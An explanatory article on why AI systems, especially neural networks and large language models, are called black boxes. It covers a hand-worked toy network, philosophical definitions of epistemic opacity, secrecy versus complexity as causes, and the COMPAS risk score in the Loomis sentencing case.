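# Opacity in AI Systems and the "Black Box" Framing

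## How a neural network turns an input into an output

An AI system is opaque when people can observe what goes into it and what comes out, but cannot follow what happens in between. Engineers and journalists call such a system a black box. Most of the systems that now get the name are neural networks, programs that turn one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The best known are large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. "LLMs are black boxes," the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American. Fortune (2025) also used the label, reporting that how a model reaches any particular response is a mystery even to the researchers who build it. This was still true in September 2026, when VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that leading developers admit they do not fully understand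 their own systems.

The label "black box" is a little odd, because anyone who has a network's file can inspect everything inside it. Researchers can print every number set by training and record what each component computes for any prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares this to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode for every neuron. Yet the numbers are not an explanation of the model's behavior, and they are a poor guide to how it will respond to a new prompt. The easiest way to see how both can be true is to work through the arithmetic of a network small enough for pencil and paper.

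### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network consists of small computing units called neurons. The name comes from a simplified 1943 model of the brain cell, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) notes that modern networks no longer draw on biology. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs one number. Specialists call the constant a bias and use "parameters" for weights and biases together, though "weights" can loosely mean both.

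A neuron's activation is the number it outputs. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next, whereas activations exist only while the network processes a particular input. A different input produces different activations.

Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, though anyone with the weights can calculate what happens in them. Many networks also replace a hidden neuron's sum with zero if it is negative. This rule is written max(0, z), the larger of zero and the sum z.

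### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network takes two switches as input, x1 and x2, each off (0) or on (1). It should output 1 when exactly one switch is on, and 0 otherwise.

A single weighted sum cannot do this. To give 0 when both switches are off, its constant has to be 0. To give 1 when either switch is on alone, each switch needs a weight of 1. But then two switches give 2, and the right answer is 0. The network needs a hidden layer, and two hidden neurons are enough:

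h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

This is a standard teaching example from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. It has only four possible inputs, so a reader can check all of them.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 |
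| 1 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(0, 2) = 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 |

Each part has a plain meaning. The activation h1 is the number of switches that are on. The activation h2 is zero unless both are on, so it detects that case. The output is h1, minus 2 when both switches are on. Even the rule about negative numbers has a clear purpose. When both switches are off, the sum inside h2 is −1, and without the floor at zero the network would output 2 instead of 0.

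Nothing about this neural network is opaque. It has nine parameters, four of them zero or negative, and a couple of sentences explain them all.

### Where the weights come from

A person chose the weights in the switch network, but in practice nobody does. The designer decides how many layers and neurons the network has and how they connect, which fixes a broad family of possible calculations. Training then finds one calculation in that family.

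The switch network can show how training adjusts a weight. Suppose the weight on h2 starts at −1 instead of −2, and everything else is already right. With both switches on, the network outputs 2 − 1 = 1, an error of 1. Lowering the weight would shrink the error, so the training program lowers it by, say, half the error, to −1.5. The output is now 0.5. Repeating this step takes the weight to −1.75, then −1.875, and so on towards −2. The other three inputs don't affect this weight, because h2 is zero for all of them. Nobody specified that the network needed a detector for "both", or that the weight should be −2.

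Real training starts from random weights and adjusts all of them together, using calculus to work out which way to move each one. In university lecture slides that work through the same switch example, Kang notes that these methods find a sufficiently low error, not the lowest possible one. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. The program compares the prediction with the actual word, adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, and repeats this trillions of times.

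A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train models further, first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and finally on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. All of these stages change the same weights, and none involves writing down a rule for the model to follow.

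*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes older programs that several US states use to decide who qualifies for benefits. People wrote the rules in code, and failures typically came from a rule that somebody had coded wrongly, which is the kind of error people can find. By contrast, Amazon trained its abandoned tool for screening job applicants on ten years of résumés, and the tool marked down applications that referred to women's colleges or sports. That preference arose from the way the weights had adapted to past data and wasn't contained in any single line of code.

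A system that learns from data can still be readable. A scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which estimates the risk of child abuse or neglect, also gets its numbers from past records. But it uses a simple statistical formula, so auditors can look up which factors raise a family's score. Rystrøm and colleagues add that hand-written rules can also become unreadable, because thousands of intersecting rules can be more than anyone can hold in mind.

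### From nine parameters to billions

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Reading them aloud at one per second would take nearly 13,000 years. In *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens* (2026), Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review writes that the parameters of a 200-billion-parameter model, printed in 14-point type, would fill 46 square miles of paper, roughly enough to cover San Francisco. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the largest models have many trillions of parameters.

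A language model has a more elaborate layout than the switch network, but it still overwhelmingly uses multiplication and addition, with a few simple functions like max(0, z) in between. However, it lacks a simple explanation of what each neuron does. The explanation "h2 is positive only when both switches are on" was easy to arrive at because the task has four possible inputs and somebody picked the weights with that idea in mind. In a language model, nobody assigned a job to any neuron, nobody can list the possible inputs, and a single output depends on an enormous number of activations at once.

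A neural network is hard to understand partly because of its size, but also because its weights have no names. A conventional program can also run to millions of lines, but its programmers named the parts and had reasons for including them, and some of those reasons are recorded in comments or remembered by someone.

### One token at a time

A language model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each token it could produce next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In English most tokens are whole words, while words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

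The software first replaces each token of the prompt with an index number, and each index number with a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, known as an embedding. The embeddings pass through the layers, and the last layer outputs the probabilities. In the textbook's illustration, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks the most probable token or, depending on a setting called temperature, a somewhat less probable one, which is why the same prompt can lead to different replies. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the calculation again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

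A language model answers questions in the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", the most likely continuation begins with "Charles", and once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" becomes very likely. The weights stay fixed, and only the text and the activations change from one step to the next.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a problem might ask how much seed a man needs if he feeds the birds half a cup every morning and another half every afternoon from December through February. A model might first write that 31 + 31 + 28 makes 90 days, then that he uses one cup a day, and only then give the answer, 90 cups. The technique began as a way of writing prompts. Users included a few worked solutions, and the model's output followed the pattern. Developers now train models to do this by default by rewarding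 correct answers to problems that a program can check.

A model's chain of thought can affect its answer, because the model computes each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. But the model generates this text token by token, like the rest of the reply. The chain of thought is not a direct record of the activations, and researchers have to test how well it reflects them.

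### What three people can see

How much of this process can be inspected depends on who is looking, so *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. Three people might see very different amounts of the same model.

A user sees their prompt and the reply, and in some products a version of the chain of thought. The user normally does not see the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's text (Claude's is thousands of tokens long). The user also does not see the probabilities, activations or weights.

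That is roughly the position of someone who knows the switch network only by its four answers, and four answers do not settle how it works. Here is another network that gives exactly the same ones:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = h1 + h2

This network computes the difference between the switches, without counting them or detecting when both are on. Its output matches the counting network's for every setting of the switches but can differ on other inputs. With x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, for example, the counting network outputs 0 and the difference network outputs 2. Testing only the ordinary switch settings would not reveal this.

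Someone who downloaded the weights of the two networks could tell them apart at a glance. Developers of open-weight models allow such downloads, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, record its activations, or change a weight and observe the effect on the output. A quick look at the weights is not enough for a large model, but these experiments are still possible. The training data are usually still unavailable. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of its data required by the standard definition of open source. It also describes a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which published a model's weights, data and training code.

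An employee of the developer who has the right permissions can have the widest view of a model. They can examine its weights and activations, even if the company never releases it, as well as the training data, the code, and the examples and ratings used during development. Outsiders mostly lack this access for commercial models. Jurafsky and Martin say they don't know the details of how companies train these models, and a public agency that builds a service on one depends on its supplier for that information.

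Anthropic has every weight in its models but, by its own account, does not understand how they do most of what they do. Its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the strategies the models learn during training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

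## What it means for a process to be opaque

Anthropic's trouble understanding its own models shows that opacity involves more than a lack of access. Philosophers of science took up the problem before chatbots existed, mostly because of computer simulations, and named it epistemic opacity ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). They largely agree that climate simulations are opaque in this sense, but they disagree about what a person is missing when a process is opaque to them. A neural network with published weights is a good test of their answers.

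### Not knowing every element

The debate goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who in 2004 called many simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of their steps. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, then gave two general definitions:

- A process is *opaque* to a person at a given time if, at that time, the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements.
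- A process is *essentially opaque* to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

The first condition is easy to meet, since a single unknown element is enough, even one the person might learn tomorrow. The second depends on what "impossible" means. A person with unlimited memory who can do a trillion sums in a morning is logically possible, so Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, take it to mean impossible for humans as they are, with limited time and mental capacity. Humphreys meant much the same, and wrote elsewhere that humans can no more have unbounded memory than they can see atoms.

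Neither definition specifies what counts as an element, and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, shows how much trouble this causes. His running example is HadCM3, a British Met Office climate model that in one application projected a global average sea-level rise of 0.44 meters between 1990 and 2100. Suppose each element is large, such as the state of the model's climate in one year. There are then only 110 elements, and a scientist can learn them all by looking them up in the output, so the simulation is not opaque to her.

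Now suppose the elements are single additions and multiplications. The model advances in half-hour steps, so simulating 110 years takes about 1.9 million steps, each with a great many operations. Nobody can know all of these operations, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, since scientists use plenty of instruments without knowing every detail of how they work. If the operations are not relevant, not knowing them does not make the simulation opaque either.

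Humphreys could answer that relevance depends on what the person is trying to find out. Beisbart thinks this makes the problem worse, because a process would then not be opaque to anyone who didn't care how it worked.

### Too many steps to check

Durán and Formanek try to repair the definition by treating a computation as a justification, a chain of steps that gives someone a reason to accept the result. They call a process opaque to a person who lacks access to the steps and cannot survey them all. A person has access if they can obtain each step, which may be impossible if the computer discards its intermediate results. Surveying means checking every step in a finite time. A program that only prints "hello world" is transparent to someone who knows the processor's circuits, because that person can justify everything the machine does.

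The idea of surveying comes from an argument about a mathematical proof. The four-color theorem holds that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer, which showed that more than 1,000 configurations each have a property called reducibility. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko pointed out in 1979 that no human could check the configurations by hand in a reasonable time, and called the proof unsurveyable. Paul Teller replied that the mathematicians had surveyed all the configurations, but with a computer's help.

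This repair avoids Beisbart's dilemma. A climate simulation is too long to check by hand however someone divides it, so it no longer matters which pieces are the "real" elements. Teller's reply is harder to answer. If the knower is a person together with a computer, many processes that are opaque to the person alone stop being opaque. Beisbart leaves open whether such a pair can count as a knower.

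The definition is also unclear about neural networks with published weights. Taken literally, it counts a process as opaque only if a person both lacks access and cannot survey the steps. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can record every activation, so such a network would count as transparent. Durán and Formanek clearly don't intend this, since they discuss a person who has full access and still cannot check everything. If being unable to survey the steps is enough, the network is opaque. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so checking even one token by hand would take thousands of years.

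The second problem is that such a check would not show that the network's answer was right, because nobody wrote down equations that the trained network was supposed to solve. It would show only that the computer had multiplied correctly, which hardly anyone doubted. Checking the proof, by contrast, would show that the theorem is true, and checking the climate simulation would show that the computer had solved the modelers' equations properly. The definition classifies the network as opaque, as expected, but for a reason that has little to do with what puzzles people about it.

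Beisbart raises a related objection, that someone could have all the knowledge the earlier definitions ask for and still not understand a simulation. Scientists already call the task of checking that a program solves its equations "verification", and because they know they can't do it by hand, they run the program on problems with known answers. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable rose above 1 at some step, and that one step earlier it was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. She may not realize that the variable rose above 1 because of those earlier values, and she can't necessarily tell what would have happened if one of the steps had gone differently.

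### Understanding why the result came out

Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that scientists find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. He has in mind scientists of average ability who know how the method works and what went into it, and who have just applied it for the first time.

One correct explanation is enough to know why HadCM3 gave 0.44 meters, and Beisbart considers three kinds. The first would follow electrical states through the hardware, and the second would follow the arithmetic of the computation. Both are too long for anyone to know. Scientists can know all of the third, which uses the terms of the model: the ocean and atmosphere started in a certain state, they obey certain equations, and the computer solved those equations well enough.

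Understanding a result is harder than knowing a good explanation of it. Beisbart adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's idea that someone who understands a result can also handle nearby cases. For the sea-level simulation, that would mean being able to say how much the sea would rise if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to change to get 0.32 meters instead. Nobody can work this out from the equations, so the simulation is opaque even to people who know the explanation.

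An obvious objection is that the scientists could change the clouds and run the program again. Beisbart's first answer is that this takes a lot of computing time. A month of simulated climate in a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours on one type of processor, and at that rate the 110 years would take 220 days. This reply seems weak because it makes opacity depend on how long a rerun takes. Anyone can test a changed prompt on a language model in seconds, but that hardly makes the model transparent.

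Running a model again with different settings produces another outcome, which then needs explaining too. Beisbart cites a group of climate scientists who varied their model's settings and reported little effect on how efficiently the ocean took up heat. They said the next stage of their work would be to understand why. Repeated runs can give scientists a feel for a model, but Beisbart notes that they mostly learn the direction of a change and not its size.

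The four-color proof does fairly well on this test. Mathematicians understand its overall strategy: if some map needed five colors, the smallest such map would have to contain one of the configurations, and reducibility rules that out. But the reducibility step is opaque, because they have no explanation for why all of the configurations are reducible beyond the fact that the computer checked each one.

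The neural network is the hardest of these systems to explain. People can explain the climate simulation in terms of oceans and clouds because people built those into it, but nobody built comparable parts into a language model. Unless researchers can find parts of the trained network whose jobs they can describe, they can explain it only through its hardware or its arithmetic, and both explanations are too long for anyone to know. The switch network has such parts, and anyone who has followed the example can say what would happen if the weight on h2 were −1 instead of −2. Beisbart does not say whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation, only that a definition with degrees lets people ask.

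His version is vague in its own way, since someone has to decide how much difficulty makes a process opaque. But it comes closest to describing Anthropic's situation, because the company has access to every number in its models without knowing why they produce the outputs they do.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

A climate scientist who wants to make a simulation less opaque needs to know which part she doesn't understand. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes between knowing the algorithm (the general rules that turn inputs into outputs), knowing how the code implements it, and knowing what happened in a particular run on actual hardware and data. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise, and considers only what skilled people with access to the system still don't understand.

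Someone can have any one of these without the others. Climate models contain many kludges, local fixes that programmers add to make the program work, not because of any theory about the climate. A model might have a tidy algorithm on paper while its kludges change what it computes. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew their algorithm well, but when they ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, they found coding errors that others in the field had not noticed. And when cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope, reading the algorithm or the code won't reveal the error, because it occurred only in that run.

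Julian Newman, whose view Durán and Formanek discuss, blames opacity on poor software engineering. Well-designed programs consist of modules that people can understand and correct separately. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details on purpose, because a programmer who uses a module is not supposed to need them. Better engineering would plausibly help with a climate model full of kludges, but it would help much less with a neural network, which already consists of very simple units. Creel points out that when the units are this small and numerous, a map of how they connect explains little.

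Published weights therefore supply much of what Creel asks for at the level of code and run. She writes that someone with the weights and an image could trace each neuron's response through to the final classification, at least in a smaller network. They still wouldn't know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, because they would lack the algorithm. "Algorithm" is ambiguous here because machine learning involves two. Researchers know the one that adjusts the weights in full, but not the one that the finished network carries out.

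### What a network learned and how it learned it

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) call these two kinds of ignorance prediction opacity, which is not knowing which patterns in the world a trained network has picked up, and learning opacity, which is not understanding how its weights developed during training. Either can occur alone. A person who had never seen the switch network's training could tell that one of its neurons detects "both", while a person with a complete log of a language model's training might not know what the model had learned.

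Not knowing what a network learned can have practical consequences. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how a network might sort medical scans into cancer and non-cancer by relying on non-medical information in the images, yet its scores would look excellent. In older methods, a psychiatrist might choose which features of a brain scan a program should use, such as the thickness of the cortex, and colleagues could argue about the choice. When a network constructs its own features, they have nothing so definite to discuss. Humphreys, in later work that Ratti discusses, called this representational opacity. A network's representations are spread over many units, and people have to infer what they stand for. Ratti thinks Humphreys's conclusion is too pessimistic, since scientists still control other important parts of the process.

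Learning opacity has received less attention. Stein and Raidl trace it to three properties that neural network training shares with complex systems in nature.

One source of opacity is sensitivity to starting conditions. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula from population biology, in which each new value is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value. Starting from 0.51, the tenth result is about 0.53, but starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. Neural networks are sensitive to how researchers draw the random starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which changing only the settings of the random distribution altered the error on test data by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network failed to train with one method of drawing the weights but trained with a different one.

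These results are a little weaker than the comparison with nature suggests. The formula is sensitive to a tiny change in one number, whereas the experiments changed how every starting weight was set. Stein and Raidl concede that calling this change "small" is a matter of judgment.

The switch network is big enough to show another property, feedback. With both switches on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2a + c, where a is the weight on h1 and c is the weight on h2. Suppose a has its correct value, 1, and c again starts at −1 instead of −2, so the error is 1. The training program lowers each weight by a tenth of the error times the activation it multiplies.

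If only c can move, it goes to −1.1, the output falls to 0.9, and c's next step is 0.09. If a can move as well, it drops to 0.8, the output falls to 0.5, and c's next step is only 0.05. But the change in a also lowers the output to 0.8 instead of 1 when one switch is on, and correcting that error pushes a back up. Each weight's next step therefore depends on the other's current value. In a large network, billions of weights depend on one another in this way, and Stein and Raidl suspect that this is one reason researchers have no manageable theory of how individual weights develop. Researchers run experiments instead, and the results are, as usual, hard to generalize.

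The last property is sensitivity to context, which for a neural network means its training data. Both the content and the order of the examples matter. In a 2009 study, researchers trained a network to classify shapes, starting with easy ones such as squares and circles and then switching to more varied rectangles and ellipses. The timing of the switch affected how well the network classified new shapes. In another case, researchers altered a single training image too slightly for people to notice, and the retrained network changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have anticipated by looking at the data.

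Full access does not remove any of this. Stein and Raidl add that training without these properties would be a fundamentally different kind of learning, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. One of their examples is predators and prey, where no usable formula tracks each hunt, yet two short equations describe how the populations rise and fall. They suggest looking for a similarly coarse description of training. If one exists, researchers could understand a good deal about how networks learn without being able to say why a given weight ended up at 0.013. The three properties make a strong case that training can't be predicted in fine detail, but a weaker case that it can't be understood at all.

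### Opaque to whom, and how much

Humphreys's definitions mention a person and, in the basic version, a time, because a process can be opaque to one scientist but not to her colleague, and can become clear to her later. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, concludes from this that opacity comes in degrees. If it were a yes-or-no property, a simulation would be just as opaque to someone who knows all but one of its relevant elements as to someone who knows none. San Pedro adds that essential opacity limits how far opacity can be reduced. People can often make a process less opaque to themselves, but the limits of their minds may stop them from making it fully transparent.

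Müller grades opacity by who could overcome it. He calls it shallow when, for example, a bank's customer doesn't know why a system refused them a credit card but the bank could find out. In the standard case, the bank's experts don't know either. He calls it deep when the experts could not possibly find out.

This leaves the question of whose ignorance matters. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) counts a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the process's steps in time to act. A reader of his post objected that fridges and mountain bikes would then be opaque too, since most people don't know how they work. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances and on who is responsible.

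Another reader proposed asking whether the relevant experts can work out the cause when something fails. They usually can with a fridge. Schliesser argues that with a language model, investigators may be able to show that its output contributed to an accident but still be unsure which instructions or internal states produced that output.

Creel would reject the time limit. She notes that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but people can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. In her view, the obstacle to understanding is a program's size and complexity, not its speed. The time limit makes more sense when it is based on a particular person's needs. A doctor who must choose a treatment today cannot use an explanation that arrives next month, but an accident investigator can.

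Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to explaining opacity by what people lack, such as technical skill or enough memory, as most accounts do. Alvarado argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from such limits or change with them, so they cannot explain it. Stein and Raidl reach a similar view of learning opacity, which they attribute to the structure of machine learning rather than to restricted access or the limits of human minds.

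Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "opacity". Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers sometimes use the word for a property of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with them. The feedback among a network's weights exists regardless of who is looking, and in that sense the source of the opacity lies in the system. But how difficult a process is to understand also depends on who is trying to understand it. Beisbart's definition can accommodate both points because it fixes the person as an average scientist who knows the set-up and lets the process vary.

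Alvarado's stronger claim requires a process that would stay opaque however capable the person became, and it is not clear that neural network training is one. Someone who could carry out an entire training run in their head and compare it with thousands of variations could anticipate the effects that surprise Stein and Raidl's researchers. No human will ever do this, which is what Humphreys meant by essential opacity.

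## Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity as separate causes

Philosophers' definitions of opacity mostly concern scientists who have full access to a system and still don't understand it. Many other people don't understand a system simply because its owner won't tell them how it works. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, note that restricted access, like complexity, can make a model a black box.

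The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Research on neural networks doesn't help a loan applicant whose bank keeps a simple formula secret, and a law that forces a company to publish its model's weights doesn't explain what the weights mean.

### Three causes and their remedies

The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave the best-known classification in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). She distinguishes between:

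- secrecy, where a company or government withholds how a system works. The remedy is disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor who keeps the details confidential.
- technical illiteracy, where the code may be available but most people can't read it. The remedy is education.
- the scale and complexity of machine learning, where even people who read code well can't follow what the trained system does. This calls for technical research, simpler models or, in some sensitive areas, a decision not to use machine learning at all.

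Burrell illustrates complexity with a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. A person might describe a 7 as a horizontal bar and a diagonal line. The network's hidden neurons don't divide up the task this way, and their weights reveal little about how it distinguishes one digit from another. Burrell already had access to the whole network, so disclosure would not have helped her.

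Education is a slow remedy, but people can also rely on experts. A defendant who can't interpret a statute hires a lawyer, and one who can't read code could hire a programmer. This only works if the programmer can see and understand the code, so a lack of expertise is often not the only obstacle.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale is more interested in how people create opacity. *The Black Box Society* (2015), which deals mainly with search engines, credit scores and finance, describes several ways they do this. Real secrecy is a barrier such as a locked door or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty to keep quiet, such as a bank employee's duty not to reveal customers' balances. Obfuscation means burying the information, as when a firm answers an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale calls the result of all of these "opacity" and defines it as "remediable incomprehensibility",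 meaning that people can't understand what is going on but could if someone chose to fix the problem.

He also suspects that firms often stay opaque to avoid or confuse regulators, and not only to protect good ideas from competitors. Outsiders have trouble checking this because a company will decline to answer questions whether it is hiding a clever method or an illegal one. The suspicion is a good reason to let someone trustworthy inspect what firms keep secret, but it isn't evidence against any particular firm.

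Pasquale's definition fits credit scores better than it fits large neural networks, because Anthropic can't make its models comprehensible just by deciding to be more open. But his point about obfuscation is a useful warning against accepting claims of complexity without question. A firm can choose a needlessly complicated method, or hide a simple one in paperwork, and then claim it is too complicated to explain.

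### Would full disclosure help?

One way to separate the causes is to imagine that a system's owner published everything about it, including the code, weights, data and development records. If a competent reader could then explain the system's results in a reasonable amount of time, the opacity came from secrecy, perhaps combined with a lack of expertise among the people affected. If not, at least some of the opacity comes from complexity, and disclosure laws will not remove that part.

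A published scorecard passes this test easily. Some US courts use one called the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release people before trial. Its score for the risk of a new arrest adds up points for seven facts about a person's age and record. Being 22 or younger counts for 2 points, a charge that was already pending counts for 3, and an earlier misdemeanor conviction counts for 1. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanor conviction gets 6 points out of a possible 13. Without the pending charge, the total would be 3. Anyone can repeat the sum, and a defendant who finds a mistake in the record can work out exactly how much it changed the score.

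The table compares this scorecard with three other systems. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. A closed frontier model is a language model that is among the most capable and whose developer keeps the weights private.

| | Simple enough for an expert to follow | Too complex for an expert to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | Public Safety Assessment: there is little left to disclose, and a reader needs only arithmetic. | Open-weight language model: anyone can inspect the weights, but experts still can't fully explain the outputs. |
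| **Secret** | COMPAS: disclosure would probably remove most of the opacity. | Closed frontier model: disclosure would put outsiders roughly where the developer's own researchers are now. |

The categories are a little too neat for language models, because the same model can be opaque for different reasons depending on what someone asks about it. An open-weight model belongs only partly in the top row, because its developer has usually kept the training data private. And although nobody can fully explain a closed frontier model, its developer could easily answer many questions about it. A novelist may want to know whether the company trained the model on her books. A hospital may want to know what instructions the model receives before a patient's message, or whether the company tested it on medical questions. The company has these answers in its files, but it may not know why the model produced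 one word rather than another.

Even a simple published rule can have effects that its readers don't foresee. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. Everyone can understand the rule, but it may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. To find out, someone has to examine data about the applicants as well as the code.

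### COMPAS and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a company that later became Equivant, developed and sold it. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues for the news organization ProPublica, describes a 137-item questionnaire. Defendants answer some of the questions, and officials fill in others from criminal records. The questions cover topics such as past arrests and whether a parent ever went to prison. The software turns the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10.

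In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report officials prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS results, which rated him high risk on all three scales shown. The judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

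Loomis appealed. He argued, among other things, that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score when Northpointe would not disclose how it weighed his answers. He could see the questions, the answers and the scores, but not the calculation that produced the scores.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that he had been able to check the facts that went into the score, since they came from his own answers and public records, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required every report that contains a score to carry written warnings. Two of the warnings are that the company treats the method as a trade secret and does not disclose how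 it weighs the factors, and that nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The court's answer about checking the facts seems weak. Someone who knows only the inputs to a score can't tell whether the score is right, or which of several input errors is worth contesting. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly spotless record of rehabilitation, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after the parole board turned him down in 2016. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who reported his case, explained that he couldn't show how much the error mattered because the weights were secret. He could have shown this easily with the Public Safety Assessment, because its weights are public.

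The warnings don't solve this problem either. A judge who reads that the method is secret learns to be careful, but not how careful to be or in which direction the score might be wrong. One of the Wisconsin justices, Shirley Abrahamson, agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief, though Abrahamson would have granted it.

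### Is COMPAS complicated?

According to Doboszewski and Elder, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a model can be a black box because it is too complex for anyone to understand or because it is proprietary. In her view, COMPAS is proprietary, but its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to understand.

The documentation does read that way. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the general form of the score for violent reoffending:

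score = −(w1 × age) − (w2 × age at first arrest) + (w3 × history of violence) + (w4 × problems with work and education) + (w5 × history of noncompliance)

The guide doesn't give the values of the weights, each of which appears only as w. If the formula is accurate, the score is a single weighted sum with no hidden layer, which makes it simpler in form than even the switch network. Some of the items, such as history of violence, are totals of several answers, but that only makes the sum longer. Anyone who had the five weights and a few scoring rules could reproduce a defendant's result with a calculator.

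Rudin also argues that courts don't need a secret tool to get this level of accuracy. She points to a one-sentence model that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three prior offenses, and no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. Similarly, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that a formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS.

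These comparisons are a good argument for using a published model, but they don't prove that COMPAS is simple, because a very complicated program can also be right 65 percent of the time. The evidence for its simplicity comes mainly from the company's own descriptions, which outsiders can't fully check.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS score and found that it did not appear to depend linearly on age, although the company had said it did. Researchers were therefore arguing about a basic fact that the company could have settled by releasing a formula. The finding hardly makes COMPAS complex, since a curve is not much harder to publish than a straight line.

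Equivant says it doesn't release the algorithms because they are a core part of its business. It has also disputed that COMPAS uses 137 answers to calculate a risk score. In its response to Dressel and Farid, it said that the risk assessment has only six inputs, and that most of the questions are for identifying what help a person needs.

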